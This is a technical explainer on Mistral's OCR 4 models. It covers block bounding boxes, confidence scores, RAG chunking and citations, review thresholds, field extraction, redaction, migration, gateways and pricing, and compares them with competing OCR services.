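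The joined paragraph needs one text and two boxes, each with its own page number. The same applies to a paragraph split between columns, if OCR 4 returns it as two blocks. Replacing the two boxes with one rectangle that contains both can highlight most of the page. For example, the first part might run from (150, 1800) to (800, 2050) at the foot of the left column, and the second from (900, 200) to (1550, 400) at the top of the right. Their areas add up to 292,500 square pixels. A rectangle around both has an area of 2,590,000, so 89% of the highlight would fall outside the paragraph.

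If OCR 4 itself returns a single box across both columns, the program can't recover the two parts from that box, but it can flag text boxes that are much wider than the others on the page and cite only the page number for them.

When a table continues onto another page, the rows there lose their column headings. Pulse, a document-extraction company, points out that the first row on the new page has to be matched to the columns on the previous page. A program can copy the headings across when both parts of the table have the same number of columns and no title comes between them.

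### Does Search Toolkit keep the boxes?

Mistral released Search Toolkit, an open-source framework for building such pipelines, as a public preview on 28 May 2026, almost four weeks before OCR 4. *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) therefore describes a product designed before the blocks were available. In the OCR 4 launch post, Mistral wrote that the model's output provides "citation-ready inputs" to the toolkit.

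The toolkit has gained some support for blocks since then. In its changelog, Mistral lists confidence scores for each chunk and "basic bounding-box support" under version 0.0.11. But the documentation leaves gaps at each stage:

- **Extraction.** In Mistral's *Document extractors*, the list of settings for the OCR extractor has no entry for blocks. The entry for inline tables mentions a setting called `use_bounding_blocks`, so the extractor can probably request blocks if a developer turns this on.
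- **Splitting.** Mistral's *Search Toolkit*, the overview page, lists splitting by character, by token, by Markdown structure and by separator. It doesn't list splitting by block.
- **Storage.** Mistral's *Document model* gives each chunk a locator made up of a page number and a range of characters. It has no field for boxes, though developers can add their own metadata.
- **Results.** The tools in *Agentic Search* return a chunk's text, source, score and character positions, but no boxes.

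"Citation-ready" is accurate for citations that point to a page and a range of characters. Mistral doesn't document whether its search results include the bounding boxes, but LightOn, another French AI company, documents a search API setting that returns boxes with results for PDFs.

A developer can check whether each chunk keeps only its own boxes by processing a scanned page with `use_bounding_blocks` on and printing the chunks before and after splitting. If the splitter copies the page's metadata to every chunk, each chunk will have the boxes of the whole page, which locate a passage no more precisely than a page number. The toolkit's code is also public, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

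The toolkit's "smart" PDF extractor can bypass OCR 4. It first reads the text stored in the PDF and uses OCR only if that text averages fewer than 200 characters per page. The text reader returns no boxes, so a lease exported from Word would have none, while a scan of the same lease could have them.

The average also hides scanned pages in mixed files. If a lease has 30 typed pages of 3,000 characters each and a ten-page scanned appendix, the average is 2,250 characters per page. The extractor then uses the stored text, and the appendix never enters the index. Developers can avoid both problems by forcing the extractor to use OCR.

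Developers can also replace any stage with their own code. According to Mistral's *Ingestion*, the extractor runs first, then the splitter, then an optional enricher that adds metadata to each chunk. The cleanest solution is probably a custom extractor that requests blocks and a custom splitter that cuts only between them. An enricher could add the boxes afterwards, but it would have to match character positions, which is fragile because the extractor strips blank space from the start of each page by default, and inline tables change the length of the text.

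Saved answers need their own copy of the page numbers and boxes. The toolkit calculates a chunk's identifier from its source and locator. If a newer OCR model adds one comma near the top of a page, later chunks on that page can get new identifiers, and a citation that stores only the old identifier would no longer match a chunk.

### Does chunking by layout improve search?

In the launch post, Mistral wrote that classified blocks "become better retrieval units", but gave no results from search tests to support this. The closest evidence in the post is a statement from a customer, Rogo, which tested OCR 4 on questions about financial documents full of charts. Rogo reported accuracy equal to that of leading document parsers at about an eighth of the cost, but it compared parsers rather than ways of dividing up the text. Its result is also hard to reconcile with OCR 4.1's chart score of 1.2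 in *ParseBench-2*, unless Rogo used another model to read the charts.

In *Evaluate Your Own RAG*, Azam, Hoorelbeke and colleagues describe building a search system for technical documents at Jimmy, a French nuclear engineering company. They started with context-aware chunking and a combination of keyword and meaning-based search, as is usually recommended. Both did worse than naive chunking with meaning-based search alone. They weren't using OCR 4's blocks, but their result is a good reason not to assume that more careful chunking finds better passages.

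In NVIDIA's tests on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, 1,024-token chunks worked better with 15% overlap than with 10% or 20%. Mistral's notebook uses 5,048-character chunks with an overlap of 50 characters, or about 1%. Block-based chunks might beat the notebook's pipeline simply because its chunks overlap so little.

Two other benchmarks measure how OCR quality, rather than chunking, affects RAG. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2025) used 8,561 page images from seven fields and 8,498 questions. It added controlled amounts of wrong text and faulty formatting to see how each affected the answers, and concluded that none of the OCR systems it tested was good enough to build a high-quality knowledge base. Its tests predate OCR 4. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues covered 11 difficult kinds of document and argued that character-level scores are a poor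 measure of how well OCR works for RAG.

Blocks probably help citations more than they help search. Markdown already marks headings, and Search Toolkit has splitters that use them. A system that splits at headings and removes headers and footers has much of the structure blocks provide, but it still can't highlight a paragraph in a scan.

Search Toolkit includes standard measures of search quality, so a company can test this on its own documents. A fair comparison would use the same OCR 4.1 output for both methods, remove headers and footers from both, and give the Markdown chunks a reasonable overlap. It should also retrieve the same amount of text with each method, because five long chunks are more likely to contain the answer than five short ones. For each question, someone should mark the sentence that answers it rather than the correct chunk, since the two methods split the text in different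 places.

A small difference between the two methods may be due to chance. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 200 questions, with block-based chunks finding the answer in 14 of these and Markdown chunks in 6. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 12% of the time.

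## What changes in data extraction, human review and redaction?

Companies also use OCR to copy values from documents into other software, such as an invoice total into a payment system. A misread digit can do more harm here than in a search system, because people may never look at the page again. Many companies therefore have staff check some of the output, and OCR 4's confidence scores can help them choose which pages to check.

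### Choosing pages for review

Without confidence scores, staff can check every page, a random sample, or the pages that fail a rule, such as an invoice whose items don't add up to its total. *LLM OCR for Financial-Aid Letters* (Chaudary, 2026) describes such rules on a platform that compares colleges' financial-aid offers. After Claude reads a letter, the program converts the amounts to a standard form, checks that the sums agree and flags problems for a person.

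A program can also use scores to pick out the pages where the model's confidence was lowest. For example, a company might scan 1,000 pages, 40 of which contain an error. If the program flags every page whose lowest score is below 0.80, it might select 100 pages, 30 of them faulty. A random sample of 100 pages would contain only about four faulty ones. Staff who review the flagged pages would catch 75% of the faulty pages, leaving ten among the 900 unread pages, an error rate of 1.1%.

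Moving the threshold trades labour for errors. The figures below continue the invented example:

| Flag pages below | Pages read | Faulty pages caught | Faulty pages missed | Error rate of unread pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 18 | 22 | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 36 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 39 | 1 | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 means reading 150 more pages to catch six more faulty ones, or 25 pages for each faulty page caught. Raising it again to 0.95 means reading 83 more pages for each additional faulty page.

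Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed error costs. If it costs €1 to read a page and €50 to miss a faulty one, the total is €600 at a threshold of 0.80, €450 at 0.90 and €550 at 0.95, so 0.90 is the cheapest of the three. If a missed error costs €1,000, reading every page is cheapest. In general, a page is worth reading if its chance of containing an error, multiplied by the cost of missing that error, is more than the cost of reading it.

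A company can get the real figures from a hand-checked sample like the one described for testing the scores. It marks each page as correct or faulty, then counts how many pages each threshold would flag and how many faulty pages it would miss. It's best to confirm the chosen threshold on a second sample, because a threshold picked for doing well on one set of pages will usually do a little worse on the next.

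A low error rate can require a lot of human review. With Munim and colleagues' strict threshold for the Bangladeshi land registers, 47% of the pages went to full review.

It also helps to apply the threshold only to the text that matters. A harmless typo in the supplier's slogan can lower an invoice page's minimum score, just as a serious error in the total can. A program can instead check the scores of the words or blocks that contain the total, the date and the account number.

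Someone should still read a few unflagged pages every month, in case the documents or the model have changed. In the example, a random sample of 50 from the 900 unread pages would have a 44% chance of including at least one of the ten faulty pages. A single audit that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the unread pages are accurate, but the combined results of several months are more informative.

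### Errors that the scores can't flag

Unsiloed AI's *Document Review With Unsiloed and TypeSafe Jev* (2026) uses a demonstration medication list with two problems. A coffee stain hides the dose of cetirizine, and the clearly printed instruction for ibuprofen is "10 tablets" three times daily. A low confidence score could flag the stained dose. The ibuprofen dose would probably score high, because the OCR correctly reads an error in the document. Unsiloed, which sells document extraction, sends the extracted values to a second model that estimates whether statements about them are true.

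Simple rules can also find some OCR errors that confidence scores don't flag. If the model skips a line of an invoice, the missing line has no score, but the items no longer add up to the total. International bank account numbers (IBANs) include two check digits that reveal any single misread digit.

Checking totals won't reveal that the model read 13 March as 18 March, but a low confidence score might. A program should therefore flag a page if it fails a rule or its score falls below the threshold.

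### The colours in Mistral's worked example

In the worked example's coloured display, Mistral shows words below 60% in red, those from 60% to 80% in orange, those from 80% to 95% in yellow, and the rest in white. The code uses these bands only for display, not to select words for review, and Mistral gives no error rates for them. A word scored at 96% would be white, but Munim and colleagues would have sent a page with a field at 96% to full review.

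The code shows the words the model was sure of in white letters, which are readable on a dark screen but invisible on a white page. Developers who reuse the code will probably want to change that colour.

### Do reviewers trust high scores too much?

People who work with automated systems sometimes accept the output without checking it properly. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it in fields such as aviation and medicine. In document review, someone might correct the one word highlighted in orange on a page, skim the rest and miss a wrong digit in a word with a high confidence score.

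Mistral's launch post includes no test of how human reviewers use the confidence scores. A company can test this by planting errors in high-scoring words and showing colours based on the scores to only half of the reviewers. If reviewers without the colours find 45 of 50 planted errors and those with them find 35, the colours are probably making the review worse.

The 75% in the earlier example assumes that reviewers notice every error on the pages they read. If they notice the errors on only 90% of the 30 faulty pages they read, they correct 27, and 13 faulty pages remain instead of 10.

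For a few vital fields, such as a bank account number, the reviewer can type the value from the page image before seeing the model's version. This is slower, but it prevents the reviewer from just agreeing with the model's mistake.

### An invoice in Document AI

A payment system needs separate fields for the supplier, the invoice number, the date and the total. Mistral's Document AI can produce them from a schema, which is a list of the fields the user wants, with their data types and, if useful, a short description of each. Mistral AI's *Annotations* sets out the process:

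1. The OCR model converts the invoice to Markdown.
2. Mistral sends the Markdown, the first eight images extracted from the document and the schema to a language model that can also read images.
3. The language model fills in the schema, and the result comes back in a field called `document_annotation`, alongside the normal OCR output.

The language model is `mistral-small-2603`, which Mistral released in March 2026 as Mistral Small 4. According to Mistral AI's model page, *OCR 4.1*, annotated pages cost about a quarter more than ordinary ones.

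The process used to be different. In an older version of Mistral AI's *Annotations*, Mistral sent every page of a PDF to the language model as an image, and the OCR output played no part in filling the fields. The change may have come on 27 January 2026, when Mistral updated document annotations and removed a limit of eight pages. (The worked example still processes only the first eight pages, so anyone who copies it unchanged will lose a total on page nine.)

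In the new process, the extracted fields depend on the OCR. If OCR 4 reads invoice number 48213 as 48713, the language model has no image of the full page to compare it with and will probably copy the mistake. In the old process, the language model read the number itself and could also misread it. The new process makes checking easier, because most values now come from text that a program can search.

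A program has to do that search because Mistral documents no bounding boxes or confidence scores for the fields. Its sample annotation contains only what the schema specifies. The worked example includes coordinates for images but not for document fields, and Mistral doesn't mention confidence scores in the extraction part.

Adding a "confidence" field to the schema is a poor substitute. Mistral doesn't list the OCR scores among the language model's inputs, so the model would generate the number without them. In Ferdous's test on food photographs, a model's self-reported confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

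The whole annotation may be missing. Tiwari (2026), in *mistral doc ai 2505 gives null in the data annotation schema*, reported that the May 2025 model sometimes returned no annotation for PDFs containing five or six forms, although the Markdown was fine. This is one user's experience with an old model, but a program should still treat an empty annotation as a failed extraction, not as a document without values.

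### Tracing a field back to the page

A single request can return the blocks, the word scores and the filled-in schema. To find where a value came from, a program can then:

1. Ask in the schema for each value exactly as printed, together with the words beside it, such as "Total Due".
2. Search the `content` of every block for the value.
3. Use the bounding box of the block that contains it. If the value occurs more than once, use the words beside it to choose.
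4. Find the same place in the page's Markdown and take the lowest score among the words of the value.

If an extracted value isn't in any block, the language model has reworded, calculated or invented it, and a person should look at the page.

The Palo Alto parking permit in Mistral's documentation has several of these difficulties. The amount "$15.00" appears twice, as the total due and as the total paid. The permit expires on the day of purchase, so if the schema specifies dates in the form 2024-08-19, the purchase and expiry fields hold the same value, and neither matches the printed "Aug 19, 2024". The ticket number, 00005883, becomes 5883 if the schema defines it as a number instead of text.

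A calculated value may not appear on the page. In one of Chaudary's examples, the cost of attending a college minus the grants gives a net price of $18,800, and a $5,500 loan is left out of the subtraction. If the college's letter doesn't print $18,800, no block contains it. It's better to extract the cost and each grant as printed, trace them separately and do the subtraction in ordinary code, so that a reviewer can see all the amounts that went into the result.

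A developer who uses a different language model in place of Document AI can avoid most of the searching. The program labels the blocks, as it would for cited answers, and prompts the model to return a block label with every value. A calculated value can have several labels. The program should still check that a printed value is in the block with that label.

Tracing shows where the characters came from but not whether the language model chose the right ones. Suppose a driver has paid $5.00 of the $15.00 owed, and the model puts $15.00 in the field for the total paid. The field would be wrong, but the word score could still be 0.99 because OCR 4 read the amount correctly. If the value is in a table, the reviewer also has to find the right row.

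### Does a signature block mean that someone signed?

The true-or-false signature check that Microsoft suggests can save a lot of work on, say, 5,000 old leases, because staff can start with the ones that have no `signature` block.

A lease usually needs at least two signatures, so the program should count the signature blocks and compare their positions with the printed names. A lease with a signature above "Tenant" but none above "Landlord" is incomplete, even though it would pass a check for whether any signature is present.

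The block type score helps only with regions the model has labelled as signatures. If the model labels a signature as an `image` or misses it, there is no low signature score to flag. A person should therefore check leases that appear unsigned as well as those with doubtful signatures.

OCR 4 detects signatures but doesn't verify that they are valid. On a lease, for example, the signature block doesn't show whether the landlord was the one who signed, whether the signer had authority to do so, or whether someone pasted in a signature image from another document. When OCR 4 returns a name, it has transcribed the handwriting without comparing it with a known sample.

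Digital signatures are cryptographic data inside the PDF file and may leave no visible mark on the page. Software can verify them from the original file, but not from a page image or OCR text.

### Redaction

Redacting a document means permanently removing private information from it before sharing it. Mistral lists redaction as a use of OCR 4 but reports no test of it in the launch post. The model doesn't label personal information, so another program or a person has to decide which text to remove.

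OCR 4's output suits redaction best when a whole block must be hidden. A program can cover every signature, or every page header that contains a patient's name. The output is less useful for redacting single words. To hide a tenant's name in a ten-line paragraph, a program that has only OCR 4's bounding box must cover all ten lines, which may be unacceptable if the recipient is entitled to read the rest.

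Other tools can supply smaller rectangles. Tesseract returns a box for each word, and libraries such as MuPDF can find the positions of words in a PDF that already contains text. A program could use OCR 4 to read a difficult page and one of these tools to locate the name, though the two outputs may spell it differently.

In redaction, missed text is more dangerous than an oversized box because the missed text stays visible. If OCR 4 skips a paragraph, a search for the tenant's name won't find it there. The search will also miss names inside pictures, such as a photographed identity card, because image blocks have no text. It will miss names that OCR 4 misspells too, unless it allows for near matches.

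If a file contains a name 200 times and the system finds each occurrence with a probability of 99%, it leaves two visible on average, and the chance that it hides all of them is only 13%. For documents that are going to be published, someone should look at every finished page, whatever its confidence scores. They should also check the edges of the boxes, since widening a box by a few pixels won't help if the box misses a whole line.

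Drawing a black rectangle on a PDF usually leaves the text underneath in the file, where anyone can copy it. The program also has to delete that text, and MuPDF has a function for this. Another method is to turn the covered pages into images and build a new PDF from those. Names can also survive in the file's comments and properties, and in any OCR text saved with it.

Hidden text may have affected OCR benchmarks. Mistral found faults in the reference texts, including transcriptions of redacted regions. The words may still have been in the PDF beneath the black bars.

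### Uses that Mistral excludes

Mistral describes OCR 4 as "a document-understanding model, not a decision-maker" and rules out several uses:

- diagnosing patients
- advising on the law or judging legal questions
- making financial decisions with a lot at stake
- running systems whose failure could endanger people
- tasks that need an immediate response
- processing sound, video or anything else that isn't a document.

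The same launch post recommends OCR 4 for invoice processing and compliance checks, especially in law, finance and healthcare. These uses are compatible with the exclusions if the model only reads the document and a person decides what to do. It is less clear whether they are compatible when software acts on the scores. If a company automatically pays every invoice with a score above 0.95, it can pay the wrong amount because of a misread total, without anyone approving the payment.

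It is also unclear whether OCR 4 suits tasks that need speed. Microsoft advertises a response format that lets AI agents start "citing, extracting, or acting" before OCR 4 has finished the document. But Mistral excludes tasks that need an immediate response. An agent that pays an invoice after reading page one could miss a credit note on page three.

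## What does switching involve, and how do other services compare?

A company that already uses Mistral OCR can keep most of its code, because OCR 4 still returns the Markdown, images and page dimensions in the same fields. To get boxes and scores, its developers have to do four things:

1. Set the model name to `mistral-ocr-4-1`.
2. Add `include_blocks` and `confidence_scores_granularity` to each request.
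3. Update Mistral's Python library to version 2, if the program uses it.
4. Make room in the database for the blocks, the scores, the page dimensions and the name of the model.

The library update is small. Mistral AI's *Migration guides* gives the install command, `pip install "mistralai>=2"`, and a new import line, `from mistralai.client import Mistral`, which replaces `from mistralai import Mistral`. The old line still appears in the same page's instructions for developers coming from OpenAI and in Mistral's OCR sample for photographs, so copied code may need correcting. Programs that reach Mistral through Azure also have to rename two settings, `azure_endpoint` to `server_url` and `azure_api_key` to `api_key`. Programs that send plain web requests don't need the library.

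Word scores take up the most space. Each entry in Mistral's sample is about 60 characters long, so a 500-word page has about 30,000 characters of scores for 3,000 characters of text. For a million pages, that is about 30 gigabytes of scores before compression. A company could keep only the low scores, but it would have to reprocess the pages to choose a new threshold or correct the calibration.

Text from older versions has no block positions, so archived documents have to be reprocessed with OCR 4.1 to get them. The new text may differ slightly from the old, and staff will have to carry over any manual corrections. If people rarely open the old documents, it's cheaper to reprocess each one the first time someone needs a highlight from it.

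### Missing blocks without an error

Older models return an empty list of blocks instead of an error, so a wrong model name can go unnoticed. A program that looks for signature blocks but sends its requests to OCR 3 would report every contract as unsigned.

Misspelling the parameter as `include_block` should cause an error, because Mistral's API began rejecting unsupported parameters in January 2024, according to its changelog. The correct name, `include_blocks`, causes no error even on a model that can't act on it, so that mistake is harder to catch.

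A program can guard against this by comparing the `model` field in each response with the version it expects. It should compare only the start of the name, because the name can have a suffix, as in `mistral-ocr-2505-completion` in the response for the Palo Alto parking permit. The program should also warn when a page has text in its Markdown but no blocks.

### Aliases and retirement

`mistral-ocr-latest` is an alias that Mistral redirects from one model to the next. It pointed to OCR 4.0 for 23 days before moving to 4.1 on 16 July. The alias `mistral-ocr-4` also points to 4.1. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that an alias's behaviour and price can change without announcement, and recommends naming a fixed version.

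Such a change can make an existing review threshold unreliable. Suppose a company tested version 4.0 and decided to review every page with a score below 0.90. If 4.1 makes the same mistakes but scores its output a little higher, a faulty page that used to score 0.88 might now score 0.92 and skip review. Mistral hasn't published a comparison of the two versions' scores, so users have to measure the difference themselves.

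Hand-made transcriptions can be reused to test each new version, because they stay valid whichever model reads the pages. Running 200 transcribed pages through a new version costs $0.80 at the list price. A sudden change in the share of flagged pages can also indicate that the model has changed. If 25% of a company's invoices usually go to review and the figure suddenly drops to 12%, the model is a more likely cause than the invoices.

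A fixed version name prevents these surprises until Mistral retires the model, when requests for it start failing with a 404 error. Mistral AI's *OCR 4.0* lists 29 September 2026 as that version's deprecation date, and the changelog set its retirement for the next day. That one-day gap is far shorter than the notice period in the lifecycle policy, which is six months for generally available models and one month for previews.

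Customers who followed the releases had eleven weeks to compare the two versions, from 16 July to 30 September, while those who waited for the deprecation notice had one day.

Mistral doesn't seem to have followed its own rule on aliases either. The policy reserves `-latest` for generally available models, but the alias moved to 4.1 more than six weeks before Mistral announced that version's general availability on 31 August. If 4.1 was a preview until then, the policy allowed Mistral to change it without notice, even for customers who had pinned the version. Any calibration test from those weeks is worth repeating.

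Switching is less urgent for OCR 3 users because Mistral AI's *Models Overview* lists it as available for existing integrations. Mistral AI's *OCR 2* (2025) gives a deprecation date of 27 February 2026 for OCR 2 and recommends 4.1 as the replacement.

### Gateways can lose the new fields

Some companies use Mistral's models through a gateway, a service that offers models from several providers through one API. A gateway has its own schema, which may not include everything OCR 4 can return.

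The gateway company AI/ML API advertises paragraph-level boxes and block labels on its OCR 4 page, but its schema has no parameter to request them and no field to return them. In late November 2026, the page still listed only version 4.0, seven weeks after that version's planned retirement. Portkey's *OCR* also lists 4.0 as a supported model but omits blocks and confidence scores. Its schema also lacks the page dimensions and image coordinates that Mistral already returned in 2025.

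Albert API's schema omits both new parameters but allows extra properties in requests and responses, so the missing fields may still get through. Opper documents both parameters and shows a response with blocks, but it lists only page and word confidence scores. One of Opper's sample responses gives the model as `mistral/mistral-ocr-latest`, so a program using Opper may not be able to tell which version it got.

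Bifrost, another gateway, had confidence scores but no blocks in its schema before OCR 4 came out. Its settings included "block" and "document", though Mistral doesn't offer a "document" level.

Azure users have particular reason to test confidence scores, because Azure rejected Vu Thi Mai Linh's request for them shortly before OCR 4 came out. It may accept the parameter now. A developer can check any gateway by sending the same page through it and directly to Mistral, then comparing the fields in the two responses.

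### Does streaming exist?

Customers probably can't use streaming with OCR 4, which would let a program receive the first pages of a long document while the model was still reading the rest. Microsoft says on its card for OCR 4.0 that the API's response has a new design "to support streaming", but this probably means only that the design leaves room for it. Mistral's OCR guide describes a single JSON object containing all the pages, with no setting for streaming, and the changelog has no entry for it up to 22 October 2026.

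A program can get some of the benefit by splitting the job into separate requests. The `pages` parameter accepts ranges such as "0-5", so the program can request the first six pages of a long contract, start working on them, and request the rest. Mistral charges by the page, so this shouldn't cost more.

### Prices

The price of plain OCR has doubled twice since 2025. These are the list prices per 1,000 pages in US dollars, from Mistral's page for the May 2025 model, Mistral AI's *OCR 3* and Mistral AI's *Pricing*:

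| Version | OCR only | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| OCR 2 | $1 | $3 |
| OCR 3 | $2 | $3 |
| OCR 4.0 and 4.1 | $4 | $5 |

The extra charge for annotations (now Document AI) has fallen from $2 to $1, so the total price has risen less for customers who extract fields than for those who only need text.

For a million pages, the costs are:

- $4,000 with OCR 4.1
- $2,000 with OCR 4.1 in batch mode, which processes large jobs in the background
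- $5,000 with Document AI.

In the launch post, Mistral lists the batch discount for OCR through the API but doesn't say whether it also applies to Document AI. A company that wants both word scores and block type scores needs two passes, so a million pages cost $8,000, or $4,000 in batch mode.

Mistral lists no separate charge for blocks or confidence scores, so a request costs the same with or without them. A company that needs only Markdown can stay on OCR 3 for half the price, unless it needs better text output.

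The `mistral-ocr-latest` alias presumably pointed to OCR 3 until 23 June. If so, customers who used it saw their price rise from $2 to $4 that day without any change to their code.

Mistral also sells an enterprise service with controls over where it processes data, higher usage limits and premium support, for 75% above the list price on selected APIs. If OCR is among them, it would cost $7 per 1,000 pages. The price of running OCR 4 on a customer's own machines isn't public.

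Human review can easily cost more than any of this. If it costs €1 for someone to read a page, as in the earlier example, reviewing 10% of a million pages costs €100,000. A model that cut the number of flagged pages by a few per cent, without missing more errors, would save more than the $2,000 price difference between OCR 3 and OCR 4.

### What two customers reported

Aidan Donohue, an engineer at Rogo, gave one of the two customer testimonials in the launch post. He reported roughly a seventeenth of the latency of leading "agentic document parsers", along with the eightfold cost saving mentioned earlier. If Rogo paid Mistral's list price, those parsers cost about $32 per 1,000 pages. Agentic parsers typically call a language model several times for each page, so a model that reads the page once should be much faster and cheaper. Rogo hasn't published the test behind its figures.

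Ivan Mihailov of Anaqua, which manages intellectual property deadlines for its customers, said Mistral OCR was roughly four times faster per page than Anaqua's existing provider. He didn't name that provider or compare the two services' accuracy. A misread date could cause a missed deadline, so accuracy probably matters at least as much as speed.

Mistral chose both statements for its own announcement. They are good reasons to include OCR 4 in a trial but not to expect the same savings.

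### How the output compares with other services

Google's closest product is part of a service that is also called Document AI. Google Cloud's *Enterprise Document OCR* describes output that is more detailed than Mistral's in position and less detailed in the roles of blocks:

| | Mistral OCR 4.1 | Google Enterprise Document OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit with a position | Block | Word, or single character on request |
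| Shape | Upright rectangle | Polygon, with four corners in Google's samples |
| Labels | Thirteen types, such as title, caption and signature | Levels of text (block, paragraph, line, word); optional formulas and checkboxes |
| Confidence | Page, block or word | Individual elements, such as a checkbox |
| Self-hosting | For enterprise customers | Cloud service; Google has deprecated the container version of a related product |

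Google's polygon can follow a tilted line of text. A program can convert the polygon to Mistral's rectangle by taking the smallest and largest x and y among its corners. The rectangle doesn't record the tilt, so a company that moves from Google to Mistral loses it.

Google can also score the quality of each page image from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.5, the service lists likely defects, including blur, glare and text cut off at the edge. Mistral documents no such score. Staff can tell from a warning about cut-off text that they need to scan the page again, which they can't tell from OCR 4's confidence scores. The check takes about as long as the OCR, and Google warns that it can report defects in digital documents that have none.

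Customers who need stable results may also prefer Google's approach to versions. Google offers frozen versions for up to 18 months, which would leave much more time to use a carefully tuned threshold than OCR 4.0's three months did. (This feature is itself still a preview.)

Amazon Textract and Azure Document Intelligence have returned positions for individual words for years. Textract also locates table cells and checkboxes. Azure gives a confidence score for every word, and the Microsoft moderator who answered Vu Thi Mai Linh recommended it for flagging poor scans.

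Companies that want to run a system themselves without an enterprise contract can consider open alternatives, such as the parser in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, which marks rotated blocks, or Docling, which has labels for forms.

### When word-level boxes decide the choice

For some tasks, a box around a paragraph is too large to be useful:

- Redacting a name while leaving the rest of the sentence readable.
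- Highlighting one amount in a long table, so that a reviewer doesn't have to search for it.
- Making a scanned PDF searchable. The program places invisible text over the image, and each word has to sit on top of its picture or people will select the wrong words.
- Reading forms, where the position of an answer shows which question it belongs to.

A company that mainly needs the locations of individual words should start with a service that provides them. OCR 4 is a better fit for citing paragraphs, dividing documents into sections, removing headers and finding signatures, because these tasks depend more on block types than on word locations.

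Users can also combine the two services. The Microsoft moderator suggested running Mistral's OCR for the text and Azure Document Intelligence for the confidence scores, then matching the words in the two outputs. The same method would supply word positions.

However, the scores apply to Azure's reading, not Mistral's. If Azure reads an invoice number as 48213 with a score of 0.99 and Mistral reads it as 48713, copying the score to Mistral's reading would make Mistral's error look reliable. The program should send the number to a person instead, because at least one of the services must be wrong. Even when the services agree, the number could still be wrong, since both might misread a faded 8 as a 3.
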